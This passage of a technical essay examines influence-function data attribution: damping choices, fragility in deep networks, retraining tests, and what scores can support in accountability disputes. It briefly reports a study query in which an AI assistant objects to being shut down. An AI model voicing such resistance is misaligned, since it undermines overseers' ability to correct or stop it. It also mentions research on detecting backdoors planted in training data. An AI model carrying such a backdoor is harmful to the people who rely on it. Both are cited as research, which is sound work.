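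Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to a neural network, because a network has finitely many parameters and the inverse of a finite matrix is always continuous, even if it magnifies errors a millionfold. The lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* make the same point about very ill-conditioned linear systems, but add that any rule that works for them must depend on the dimension.

The theorem is also about the worst case. *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems* (2022) explains that it allows errors in any direction, so researchers can prove that heuristic rules converge by restricting the errors. Ordinary measurement noise is often irregular enough for such rules to work. In attribution, nobody has shown that errors in the curvature matrix or the quadratic approximation meet such a restriction.

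Another option is to estimate the noise level from the spread of repeated measurements. *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* (2018) shows that averaging many measurements and using this estimate gives the best possible convergence rate with high probability. In attribution, a repeated measurement means another training run, because recomputing a gradient gives the same gradient. Extra runs reveal the noise from random seeds, but averaging them may not remove the error of the quadratic approximation.

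### How much the settings matter

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how LDS depends on λ and other settings in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. They tested influence functions computed in three ways (explicit inverse, conjugate gradients and LiSSA), along with TRAK, LoGra and TracIn. TracIn sums gradient dot products over training checkpoints, without an inverse. They computed the explicit inverse only for the network's last layer because the full Hessian didn't fit in memory.

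The experiments used a small fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. Each experiment varied one or two settings over a grid, kept the rest at their defaults, and computed LDS from 50 independently retrained models. The sweeps took about 100 hours on four A100 GPUs, not counting the retraining.

With conjugate gradients, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled LDS. Seed noise in the retrained models is unlikely to explain the increase, because it lowers LDS by about the same factor at both values of λ.

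For TRAK and LoGra, λ mattered more when the projection was larger. TRAK did badly with 8,192 dimensions and little damping, but once λ was tuned, larger projections gave a higher LDS. This helps explain why TRAK's results had sometimes worsened as its projection grew.

The best settings also did not transfer between tasks. Scores computed from the model after five epochs were the best on MNIST but poor for the ResNet-9. In some cases more training lowered LDS, and Wang, Deng and colleagues leave this as an open question.

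### A way to choose λ without retraining

The same paper derives an indicator for λ that requires only the trained model, using the empirical Fisher matrix F as the curvature matrix. The derivation replaces the rank correlation in LDS with a Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size, so that the result is differentiable with respect to λ.

Let ρᵢ be the average retrained output over subsets that contain example i, minus the average over all subsets. Define b = −(1/N) Σᵢ ρᵢgᵢ and

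tₖ = qᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFq, for k = 1, 2, 3

The correlation between predictions and outcomes is then proportional to

qᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹b / √t₂

The numerator comes from the covariance between the predictions and the outcomes, and √t₂ comes from the spread of the predictions. The spread of the outcomes doesn't depend on λ, so the expression omits it. The formula for t₂ assumes that the training gradients sum to zero, as they do at a minimum of the training loss.

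Differentiating shows that more damping raises the correlation exactly when

[qᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹b] t₃ > [qᵀ(F + λI)⁻²b] t₂

Computing b would take retraining. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the bracket on the right to √(t₃o), where o = ρᵀ(JJᵀ + NλI)⁻¹ρ and the rows of J are the training gradients. More damping therefore helps whenever

qᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹b / √(o t₁) > t₂ / √(t₁t₃)

The right side is the indicator ξ, which lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't involve b or ρ. Wang, Deng and colleagues average ξ over a set of queries for each candidate λ and choose the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

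Each eigenvector direction has a factor 1/(σ + λ) and a weight equal to its contribution to t₁. The quantity ξ is the weighted mean of these factors divided by their weighted root mean square. It is small when a few flat directions have much larger factors than the rest, and close to 1 when damping has made the factors nearly equal. The table shows this for the two-parameter model, with its curvature matrix as F.

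| λ | ξ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The rule would give λ ≈ 0.04, which removes 80% of the flat direction's contribution. It would give the same value whether that contribution predicted retraining perfectly or was pure noise, because it no longer uses any quantity that depends on retraining. The indicator is a heuristic rule in the sense of inverse-problems theory, and its support comes from experiments.

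There is a theorem behind it, but a limited one. It proves that LDS, in its Pearson form, rises with λ over some range starting at zero, under these assumptions:

- The query resembles the training data, so that its squared component along each eigenvector is roughly proportional to the eigenvalue.
- The squared components of b fall faster than the eigenvalues. This is weaker than the Picard condition, which would require them to fall faster than the squared eigenvalues.
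- The effects ρ are a linear combination of the columns of J.
- The undamped scores already correlate positively with retraining.
- The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is small enough.

According to the paper, its technical assumptions don't always strictly hold. The range of λ that the theorem guarantees also shrinks with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, so it may include only tiny values. The threshold of 0.5 is empirical and doesn't come from the theorem, but 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well because ξ changes steeply with λ in that region.

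The tests covered six settings: logistic regression on MNIST with and without projection, a fully connected MNIST network with two projection sizes, the ResNet-9, and a transformer trained on piano music. The chosen λ gave a much higher LDS than λ = 0 and was often close to the best value, both for scores based on F and for TRAK. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of F's eigenvalues was less reliable because no single quantile did well in every setting. The pattern was similar for subsets of 25%, 50% and 75% of the data.

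These are good results for a method that took about ten hours on one GPU. However, the evidence for the 0.5 threshold comes from the same six settings, and none of them includes a large language model.

### More damping or less

The gain from raising λ seems to contradict Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, who found that scores predicted retraining better when they included low-curvature directions. The two findings are compatible if the best λ lies between the extremes. Suppose the true gradient product along one direction is c, its random error has typical size e, and the filter factor is φ. The average squared error of that term is then proportional to

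(1 − φ)²c² + φ²e²

which is smallest at φ = c²/(c² + e²). When c and e are equal, the best φ is one half, and it halves the squared error compared with either discarding the direction or inverting it fully. A flat direction can therefore carry useful signal and still need damping.

The experiments fit this account. In the sweeps by Wang, Deng and colleagues, LDS typically rose with λ and then fell. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 only to expose the flat directions. Their main comparison used values from 0.0017 to 0.014, close to the 0.01 that did well with conjugate gradients.

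Solver failure may have exaggerated the threefold gain. Conjugate gradients ran for ten steps by default, and cutting λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 can require about ten times as many. The method's formula also uses H itself, so the smaller λ may have left some eigenvalues of H + λI negative, and conjugate gradients requires them all to be positive. But TRAK also did badly with little damping, and it inverts a small projected matrix directly, so solver failure can't be the whole explanation.

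Papers also use different curvature matrices, so the same λ can mean very different amounts of regularization. An example to which a two-class model assigns the correct label with probability 0.99 has a weight of 0.0099 in G, as before, but only 0.01² = 0.0001 in F. For a model that fits its data this well, λ = 0.01 damps F far more strongly than G.

The best-supported explanation is that the optimal λ is intermediate, since this fits both sets of results without assuming solver error. To measure how much the other two explanations contribute, an experimenter would have to sweep λ for several matrices on one model and run the solver to convergence each time.

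Scores that are stable over a narrow range of λ may still be unstable outside it. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for interactions between training examples to the usual first-order score. Using EK-FAC on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the paper varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1. Its own scores barely changed, while the first-order scores were somewhat less stable. The sweep didn't reach the small values at which other studies saw failures. For selecting training data, the paper used λ = 0.5, fifty times its value for attribution.

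### Diffusion models and the meaning of a reported λ

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, adapted EK-FAC influence to these models and compared it with TRAK. The next table compares their default values of λ with those in the sensitivity study.

| Method | Default λ |
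|---|---|
| TRAK, sensitivity study | 0 |
| TRAK, diffusion models | 0.000000001 |
| EK-FAC, diffusion models | 0.00000001 |
| Explicit inverse of the last layer | 0.00001 |
| LiSSA | 0.001 |
| LoGra | 0.001 |
| Conjugate gradients | 0.01 |

The nonzero defaults span seven orders of magnitude. Park and colleagues recommended no damping for TRAK, so the diffusion study used the smallest numerically stable value.

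TRAK performed badly with that default. On CIFAR-10 and a 5,000-image subset of cars and horses, TRAK often failed completely when λ was too small, as did D-TRAK, a variant that substitutes a different loss to raise LDS. EK-FAC worked reasonably well at any sufficiently small λ, and it beat TRAK in every setting, even at TRAK's best λ. Finding that best λ required an LDS benchmark of 500 retrained models per CIFAR dataset, and few users could train that many.

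The size of the projection explains part of TRAK's failure. It had 32,768 dimensions, but 5,000 training gradients can give the projected matrix at most 5,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so most of its directions had no curvature. The rank of G is less restricted for a diffusion model, because each image yields 3,072 outputs at every noise level. EK-FAC's errors along flat directions also add some unreported damping.

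Published damping values also need rescaling before they can be compared. TRAK's public code adds its damping, λ′, to the curvature of the summed loss, whereas Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues add theirs, λ, to the curvature of the averaged loss. The two are equivalent when λ′ = Nλ, where N is the number of training examples. A λ′ of 5 corresponds to λ = 0.001 with 5,000 images but only 0.0001 with 50,000, so reusing the same λ′ on the larger dataset cuts the effective damping tenfold.

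Keeping the averaged λ fixed as the dataset grows may also be wrong. If the main error is sampling error in H, it shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Under a source condition with s = 1, the best λ is proportional to the square root of that error, and so to N^(−1/4). Ten times more data would then reduce the best λ by a factor of only 1.8. Real gradients probably don't satisfy this condition, so the exponent is at best a rough guide.

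Another option is to set λ equal to the weight decay, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues do in their work on distributional attribution, so that the matrix matches the loss the model was trained on. λ then needs no tuning. With EK-FAC, they also use a pseudo-inverse to guard against rounding errors. But the weight decay may be tiny. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a collection of artworks with a weight decay of 0.000001, and damping of that size would still let an error in a flat direction grow a millionfold.

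## How fragile influence scores are in deep networks

Tuning λ is worthwhile only if some value gives useful scores. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) cast doubt on that for deep networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They compared scores with retraining on models ranging from a five-unit network to an image classifier with 25 million parameters, and the two agreed well mainly for the small models. Later researchers disputed how they had measured agreement, and traced some of the failures to randomness in training and to unsuitable solvers. In 2025, a method that doesn't invert the Hessian predicted the effect of removing data almost perfectly, which narrows down the possible sources of error in ordinary scores.

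### Failures with an exact Hessian

The Iris dataset contains four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. A network with one hidden layer of five units can learn it, and is small enough that researchers can compute and invert its full Hessian. Basu and colleagues trained such a network for 60,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent and chose the test flower with the highest loss. They took the most influential sixth of the training flowers, removed them one at a time, and after each removal trained for another 7,500 steps from the trained weights.

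With weight decay, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.97. Without weight decay, it was 0.508, and the predicted parameter shifts were much further from the actual ones. The Hessian was singular in that case, so damping of λ = 0.001 was added. The paper reports results only for this value. Since agreement with retraining can vary severalfold with λ, some of the drop in correlation may come from the damping rather than the network.

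Widening the network from 8 to 50 units also lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation fell considerably in networks with eight layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and Basu and colleagues suggest that high curvature makes the first-order estimate less accurate. High curvature can't be the whole explanation, because if the loss were exactly quadratic, the formula would correctly predict how a tiny reweighting moves the minimum, however sharp the curvature. The error depends on how quickly the curvature changes as the parameters move. In a deeper network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72, but it also raised the smallest eigenvalues, so this result doesn't show which change improved the correlation.

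On Iris, the error from replacing the exact inverse Hessian with a stochastic estimate lowered the correlations only slightly, though the drop was larger in deeper networks.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

The next test used a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST in much the same way as one that Koh and Liang had used successfully. With weight decay, the scores of the 100 most influential training images agreed with the results of retraining, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Agreement was much worse for 100 training images near the 30th percentile of scores. An analyst could therefore trust the order of the strongest influences in this network more than the order of the rest.

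For larger networks, Basu and colleagues removed each of the 40 most influential training images in turn and retrained from the trained weights for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss. Weight decay was 0.001 except in the columns marked "no decay".

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no decay |
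|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Two unrelated rankings of 40 images typically have a correlation of about 0.16, positive or negative, so correlations below about 0.3 are weak evidence of a relationship. All three correlations for ResNet-50 on MNIST fall in that range.

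Network size and weight decay don't explain all the results. With weight decay, every network tested on both datasets had a higher correlation for the highest-loss image on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, although CIFAR-10 is the harder task. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is because the same architecture is less over-parameterized on CIFAR-10. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks, VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18, also had higher correlations without weight decay. With only 40 images, the gains for the two VGG networks are well within sampling error, and the gain for ResNet-18 is borderline. LeNet's fall from 0.69 to 0.09 without weight decay is too large to be sampling error. Weight decay clearly helped some networks, but the table gives no reason to expect it to help all of them.

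The scores did worst on the most complex datasets. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation over several test images was 0.11, compared with 0.78 for the small digit network in a similar test. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, picked two test images, and removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn. Both correlations were below 0.15.

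The ImageNet result is weak evidence about the scores because the retraining outcomes were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily exceed the effect of removing one of 1.2 million training images. A shift common to all the retrained models wouldn't affect a correlation, but the retrained models also varied widely. Basu and colleagues recommended removing groups of images to get a clearer signal, but their preliminary group tests on ResNet-18 did no better, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.21.

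### Objections to the validation procedure

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found that width and depth had no significant effect on the rank correlation, and attributed the earlier trend to too little repetition and statistical testing. The largest eigenvalue still rose with network size, which also counts against the curvature explanation.

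Unlike in the original experiment, however, they computed influence for the last layer only and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a convex problem however deep the network is, and influence functions are known to work on convex problems. The absence of a depth effect is therefore weak evidence about scores for the whole network.

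On larger models, Epifano and colleagues mostly confirmed the earlier findings. Over ten repetitions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it dropped sharply as the number of parameters grew. They disagree with Basu and colleagues about what such a drop means, and they criticize the test itself on two grounds.

One limitation of rank correlation is that it ignores the size of effects. In one comparison, two networks have the same correlation of about 0.85, but the predicted and actual changes match apart from a constant factor in one network, while many of them differ greatly in the other. LDS has the same limitation. This can't explain the low correlations, however, because they mean that even the order was wrong.

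The other criticism is more serious. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which Epifano and colleagues take as a sign that the MNIST model had left its original minimum. Retraining that leaves the minimum doesn't test what an influence score predicts, a point related to the argument for the PBRF. The researchers could not say exactly where the test fails, and they conclude only that existing tests haven't shown the scores to be inaccurate, which leaves the scores unvalidated for large networks.

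### Averaging over hundreds of seeds

Even a perfect prediction of the average effect of deleting one example can correlate weakly with the results of single training runs, because those results also vary with the random seed. If the variance across seeds is 100 times the variance across deletions, Vary and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of only 0.10. Averaging 100 seeds per deletion would raise it to 0.71, and reaching 0.9 would take more than 400.

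Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed this pattern in their work on distributional attribution. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, then deleted single training examples and retrained with many seeds. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds. They describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken.

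The predictions came from unrolled differentiation, not from influence functions. In small networks on the same dataset, influence scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with unrolled differentiation late in training, and the agreement was better at low learning rates. Influence functions would therefore plausibly pass the averaged test on such a network too, but the correlation is little evidence about a ResNet-50.

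The distributional approach also requires attribution to predict how a deletion changes the whole distribution of retrained models. LDS tests only the shift in the mean output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure that shift too, along with the change in the output's variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The deletions that rank as most influential can change completely depending on whether influence is measured by the change in mean or the change in variance. In one experiment, 20 random tenths of the data were deleted in turn, 50 models were trained on what remained each time, and the deletions were ranked by each measure. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST, about what chance would produce. A method with an excellent linear datamodeling score (LDS)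 could therefore be useless for finding the data that make a model's behaviour unpredictable. In these tests, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

The size of a predicted effect also matters for such measures, and approximate curvature often gets it badly wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct the size with a single scaling factor, which requires no retraining. They choose the factor so that multiplying a training gradient by the exact Hessian and then by the scaled approximate inverse returns roughly the original gradient. The correction improved their distributional scores only slightly, but without it the changes EK-FAC predicted looked unrealistic.

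Noise in retraining can't explain everything that Basu and colleagues found. On Iris, they used full-batch gradient descent from fixed weights, which involves no random choices, and the correlation without weight decay was still only about 0.5. The only possible source of randomness in that experiment was the original network's initial weights, which Epifano and colleagues averaged over.

### How predictions fade as retraining continues

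In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) removed all the randomness and still found that influence scores lost their accuracy. They examined five assumptions behind influence functions and argue that four can be repaired. Convexity, for example, isn't necessary. If the Hessian is invertible, slightly reweighting an example leaves exactly one point near the trained parameters where the gradient is unchanged, and the influence formula gives the direction of that point. However, retraining isn't guaranteed to end up there.

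The assumption they couldn't repair is that the final parameters respond roughly in proportion to the reweighting ε. Two training runs that differ only in ε follow slightly different paths, and each step can widen the gap. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Let C bound how much the reweighting changes the gradient, relative to ε, and let A bound how fast the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. They prove that

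distance between the final parameters ≤ C ε S (1 + e^(2AS))

With A = 10, doubling S from 0.5 to 1 raises the exponential from about 22,000 to nearly 500 million. They measured the divergence directly because such bounds are often far too pessimistic. They used BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and fixed the order of the data and all random choices. From an intermediate checkpoint, they continued training with extra weight on 16 examples. The gap between the runs grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly. For the slower phase, they fitted growth rates of 30 to 130, depending on ε. At BERT's learning rate of 0.00001, a rate of 100 would nearly triple the gap every thousand steps.

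To test how this affects predictions, Schioppa and colleagues took 32 training examples and 16 test examples and slightly reduced the weight of each training example in a separate run. After every step, they correlated the 512 changes in test loss with influence scores computed at the starting checkpoint. They repeated the procedure nine times. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and stayed near zero. For the ResNet, it was never high, peaking at about 0.3 for gradient dot products, but it declined more slowly. The optimizer accounts for part of the difference, since the correlation for BERT also declined more slowly when they replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent.

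They conclude that influence functions can predict the effects of only a limited amount of further training, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake. Staying within this limit, they used influence functions to correct misclassified test examples. For each error, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, relabelled them, and trained the model on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected many more errors than relabelling random examples of the same class. For the ResNet, the success rate rose by only 2% on average.

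Their evidence doesn't fully support the broader conclusion. The bound is proportional to ε, so even exponential growth is compatible with an accurate first-order prediction if ε is small enough. The growth rate did depend on ε, which suggests that the response wasn't proportional to ε at the sizes they tested. But they correlated outcomes with scores from a single checkpoint, and such a score isn't the derivative of the whole later run. The correlation could have faded because the scores moved further from that derivative, or because any first-order prediction would have failed.

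The same experiments exposed a solver failure. The most negative eigenvalue of the ResNet's Hessian was about −5, so a weight decay of 0.0001 was far too small to make the Hessian positive definite. Influence scores computed with conjugate gradients had no predictive power at any point in retraining, because that method requires positive eigenvalues. Switching to the conjugate residual method, which minimizes the residual of the linear system and tolerates negative eigenvalues, solved the problem. If a study used conjugate gradients on an indefinite Hessian and found influence scores useless, the solver may have been the cause.

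### Differentiating through training without an inverse

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid both the single checkpoint and the inverse. They fix the initial weights and the order of the data, which makes the trained model a deterministic function of the weight on each training example. They then compute the exact derivative of the query measurement with respect to those weights by working backwards through the training run:

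1. Start with the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final parameters and optimizer state.
2. Reload the state and the batch from the previous training step.
3. Compute how the weight of each example in that batch affects the measurement through this step, and add the result to the example's total.
4. Carry the gradient back through the step, and repeat until the start of training.

For a run of T steps, the algorithm stores about log T states and recomputes the rest, which takes roughly T log T extra steps. It doesn't invert the Hessian, so there is no λ to choose.

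MAGIC predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data almost perfectly. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, its average LDS over 50 test images was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the loss, while the other two methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude and needed rescaling. MAGIC's accuracy declined as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, as expected of a first-order method.

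If a first-order prediction can be nearly exact for the removal of 500 CIFAR-10 images over an entire training run, something other than the linear approximation limits ordinary influence scores at that scale. The same result shows that the fading Schioppa and colleagues observed isn't inevitable, at least for training runs like these.

The gap between 0.25 and 0.96 cannot be attributed to inversion error alone, because MAGIC differs from an EK-FAC score in at least four ways. It needs no approximate curvature matrix, applies no damping, follows the whole training run instead of using only the final weights, and predicts the outcome for one particular seed. TRAK and EK-FAC are meant to predict the average over seeds, so even a perfect version of either would miss effects specific to one seed. Inversion and curvature errors do contribute, since ASTRA's more accurate inverse raised LDS at a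 fixed λ, and the more exact curvature matrices that Hong and colleagues tested generally raised it too. It is not yet known how much of the remaining gap comes from damping, incomplete convergence or the seed. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds, and comparing them with a well-tuned and fully converged influence score on the same retrained models, would help separate these causes.

The results also depend on smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that finding a smooth variant can take work. When training with Adam, for instance, they added a small constant inside a square root to keep the derivative from becoming extremely large. Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but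 the method then ignores the influence of any data used in those steps. MAGIC's success may therefore be partly due to training procedures that make influence easier to predict.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 query, MAGIC was still 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. But their running time hardly grows with the number of queries, whereas a thousand MAGIC queries would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. MAGIC is therefore practical for investigating a few important outputs and checking methods that need less compute, but not for attributing everything a model produces. It also needs the full training data and enough control over training to replay the run.

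### Evidence from language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known application of influence functions to language models. It used EK-FAC to compute scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model in previous work was a vision model with 300 million. Most of the experiments scanned at least 10 million pretraining sequences, a fraction of the corpus, and the scores covered only the multilayer perceptron parameters.

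"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" did not check its influence scores against retraining. It compared them with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) for five queries on a model with 810 million parameters, where EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and more accurate than gradient dot products. The paper notes that this leaves open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena it set out to understand. Its findings about larger models rest on the scores and on reading the sequences that scored highest.

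Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalize more abstractly, after comparing the most influential training sequences for models of different sizes. In one query, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Other queries showed similar differences.

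Inspection is a weak test, although that interpretation is plausible. In the ImageNet experiment by Basu and colleagues, the training images with the highest scores for a picture of a kit fox included a red wolf, a basenji, a dingo, an iguana and an elephant. Many readers would find the wolf and the dogs convincing, yet the scores barely correlated with the results of retraining. Related examples tend to have similar gradients, so a method can retrieve them without predicting what removing them would do.

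Selection also made the language-model examples look more convincing. Some high-scoring sequences got nearly all their influence from a few tokens, and these sequences often seemed irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues usually left them out of the examples they displayed, and said they didn't know whether such sequences reflected an error in the algorithm or a real effect. They did publish summaries of the full lists for several queries.

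Their quantitative findings don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text, but they still describe influence scores, not retrained models. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Individual effects were small. A score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the sequence should raise the log-probability of the whole response by 0.1, and higher scores were rare. Influence also fell almost to zero when a training sequence mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the query. Researchers can test this claim about what models learn from a sentence by training on the phrases in one order and querying in the other.

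Tests that do rely on retraining have given mixed results for language models. Schioppa and colleagues found that scores for BERT were accurate for only a few steps. Influence scores often reached an LDS of about 0.5 in the ASTRA experiments, which included a fine-tuned GPT-2. But in Ilyas and Engstrom's comparison, EK-FAC did no better than chance on Gemma-2B, and its LDS stayed below 0.4 in every setting, including GPT-2.

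These results don't necessarily conflict. The ASTRA experiments removed half the data and averaged over at least ten seeds, which makes the effect larger and the noise smaller. Ilyas and Engstrom removed as little as 1% and retrained with one fixed seed. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary influence scores can predict how a large change in the fine-tuning data affects a language model on average, but are much less reliable at predicting how a small change affects one particular model. MAGIC shows that accurate predictions are possible in that harder case too, but they require much more computation per query.

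All of these retraining tests concern fine-tuning data. Grosse and colleagues studied pretraining data in much larger models, so the tests neither confirm nor refute their findings about scale.

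## Using attribution scores to hold someone accountable

A songwriter who wants payment, an auditor who checks a supplier and an author who sues a developer all have to turn scores into a claim about a particular source. The source may be one training example or everything that one person or company contributed. Some claims demand much more of a score than others. From roughly the weakest to the strongest, they are:

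1. this example deserves inspection
2. this source mattered more than that one
3. this source helped the model rather than harmed it
4. this source earned a given share of a payment
5. this source had no effect

The table applies the last four to examples A, B and C from the toy Hessian. A positive score means that the example helped.

| Setting | Mattered more | A's share of a payment split with B | C |
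|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | B | 31% | harmed |
| Damping, λ = 0.001 | B | 45% | harmed |
| Damping, λ = 0.005 | A | 65% | harmed |
| Damping, λ = 0.02 | A | 77% | helped |
| Truncation at 0.05 | A | 83% | had no effect |

### What would defeat each claim

A mistaken claim that an example deserves inspection does little harm, because whoever inspects the example will find out. Omissions are worse, because nobody would look at an example like C, which truncation gives a score of zero. To support a claim that an example deserves inspection, an analyst needs a hit rate, meaning the proportion of flagged examples that turn out to be faulty, and a comparison with simpler ways of flagging them. Influence scores don't always do better than these simpler methods. In *Traceprop*, Nautival (2026) looked for mislabelled examples and for backdoors planted in training data, and found that gradient-based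 attribution did no better than the length of each example's gradient or the similarity of the model's internal representations.

Attribution scores can't support the claim that one source mattered more than another if regularization shrinks the two scores unequally. For example, damping may barely change source A's score but remove most of source B's because B acts through a flat direction of the loss. The best evidence comes from retraining without each source in turn and comparing the average effects, but this can take many runs. If the two effects differ by a tenth of the standard deviation across seeds, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 800 runs without each source.

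The sign of a score can be wrong even without negative curvature. Suppose example D has a gradient product of 5 along a direction with curvature 10 and −0.001 along a direction with curvature 0.001. Its exact score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it harmed the model. With damping λ = 0.02, the score becomes +0.45 because damping removes most of the harmful part. Anyone claiming that D helped therefore needs to show that retraining without D raises the query loss, on average, by clearly more than the seed noise.

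Each source's share of a payment depends on the relative sizes of the scores. Shrinking every score by the same factor would leave the shares unchanged, but damping, truncation and early stopping shrink some scores more than others. An analyst could test the relative sizes by removing sources of various kinds, retraining, and plotting the actual changes against the predicted ones. If the relative sizes are right, the points for all kinds of sources should lie along a single straight line through zero. Even if the scores are accurate, the parties still have to decide whether a source with a negative score should receive nothing or owe money.

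The claim that a source had no effect is the easiest to support by mistake, because strong regularization pushes contributions from flat directions towards zero. Failing to detect an effect in retraining doesn't establish the claim either, because the experiment may have been too noisy. Whoever makes the claim should first state the largest effect they would treat as negligible, then show that the retraining results, including their full margin of error, fall below it. They should also say which queries they tested, because a source can be irrelevant to most of a model's outputs and decisive for a few.

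### Surviving every defensible setting

The table suggests that a score should count as support for a claim only if the claim holds under every defensible choice of λ, solver and seed. An accountability claim is about the data and the model, so it should not depend on an analyst's settings. When the Hessian is ill-conditioned, several settings are usually equally defensible. If two of them give opposite answers, the scores provide no reason to prefer either, and an analyst who reports only one setting has in effect chosen the answer.

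By this standard, the toy scores support the claim that A helped, since A scores between 1.41 and 1.50 in every row. They don't support an exact payment share, only a range from 31% to 83%. They also don't support any claim about whether C helped or hurt, but this doesn't show that C had no effect. If a developer rebuts a claim by showing that it doesn't hold when λ varies, the opposite claim still isn't proved.

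A defender of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) would reject the second step of the argument, because the PBRF treats λ as part of the question. This reply is fair if the parties have agreed how far the model may move from its trained weights, in which case the requirement applies only to the solver and the seed. Otherwise, λ is still an arbitrary choice.

Settings can also agree because they share a bias. In the toy example, every λ from 0.005 to 0.1 ranks A above B, so an analyst who tested only that range would find complete agreement, even though the exact inverse ranks B first. Similarly, methods that use EK-FAC all leave out the links between layers, and methods that use only the final weights all leave out what happened earlier in training. Agreement across every setting is therefore necessary for holding someone accountable but not sufficient, and some of the evidence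 has to come from retraining.

The word "defensible" also needs a standard, because each side benefits from defining it in its own favour. A claimant can test only a narrow range of λ in which the favourable answer holds, while a defendant can add one extreme value that changes the answer. A workable rule would be to fix the range before anyone computes the disputed score, and to admit a setting only if its scores predict the results of retraining about as well as the best setting's scores do for comparable sources. This is practical for small models and some fine-tuning runs. Hardly anyone could afford the retraining for a large language model's pretraining, so the parties would have to argue about the range without a test.

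An average over seeds suits a claim about how a company trains its models, but not a claim about one deployed model.

### Why an LDS of 0.5 says little about one example

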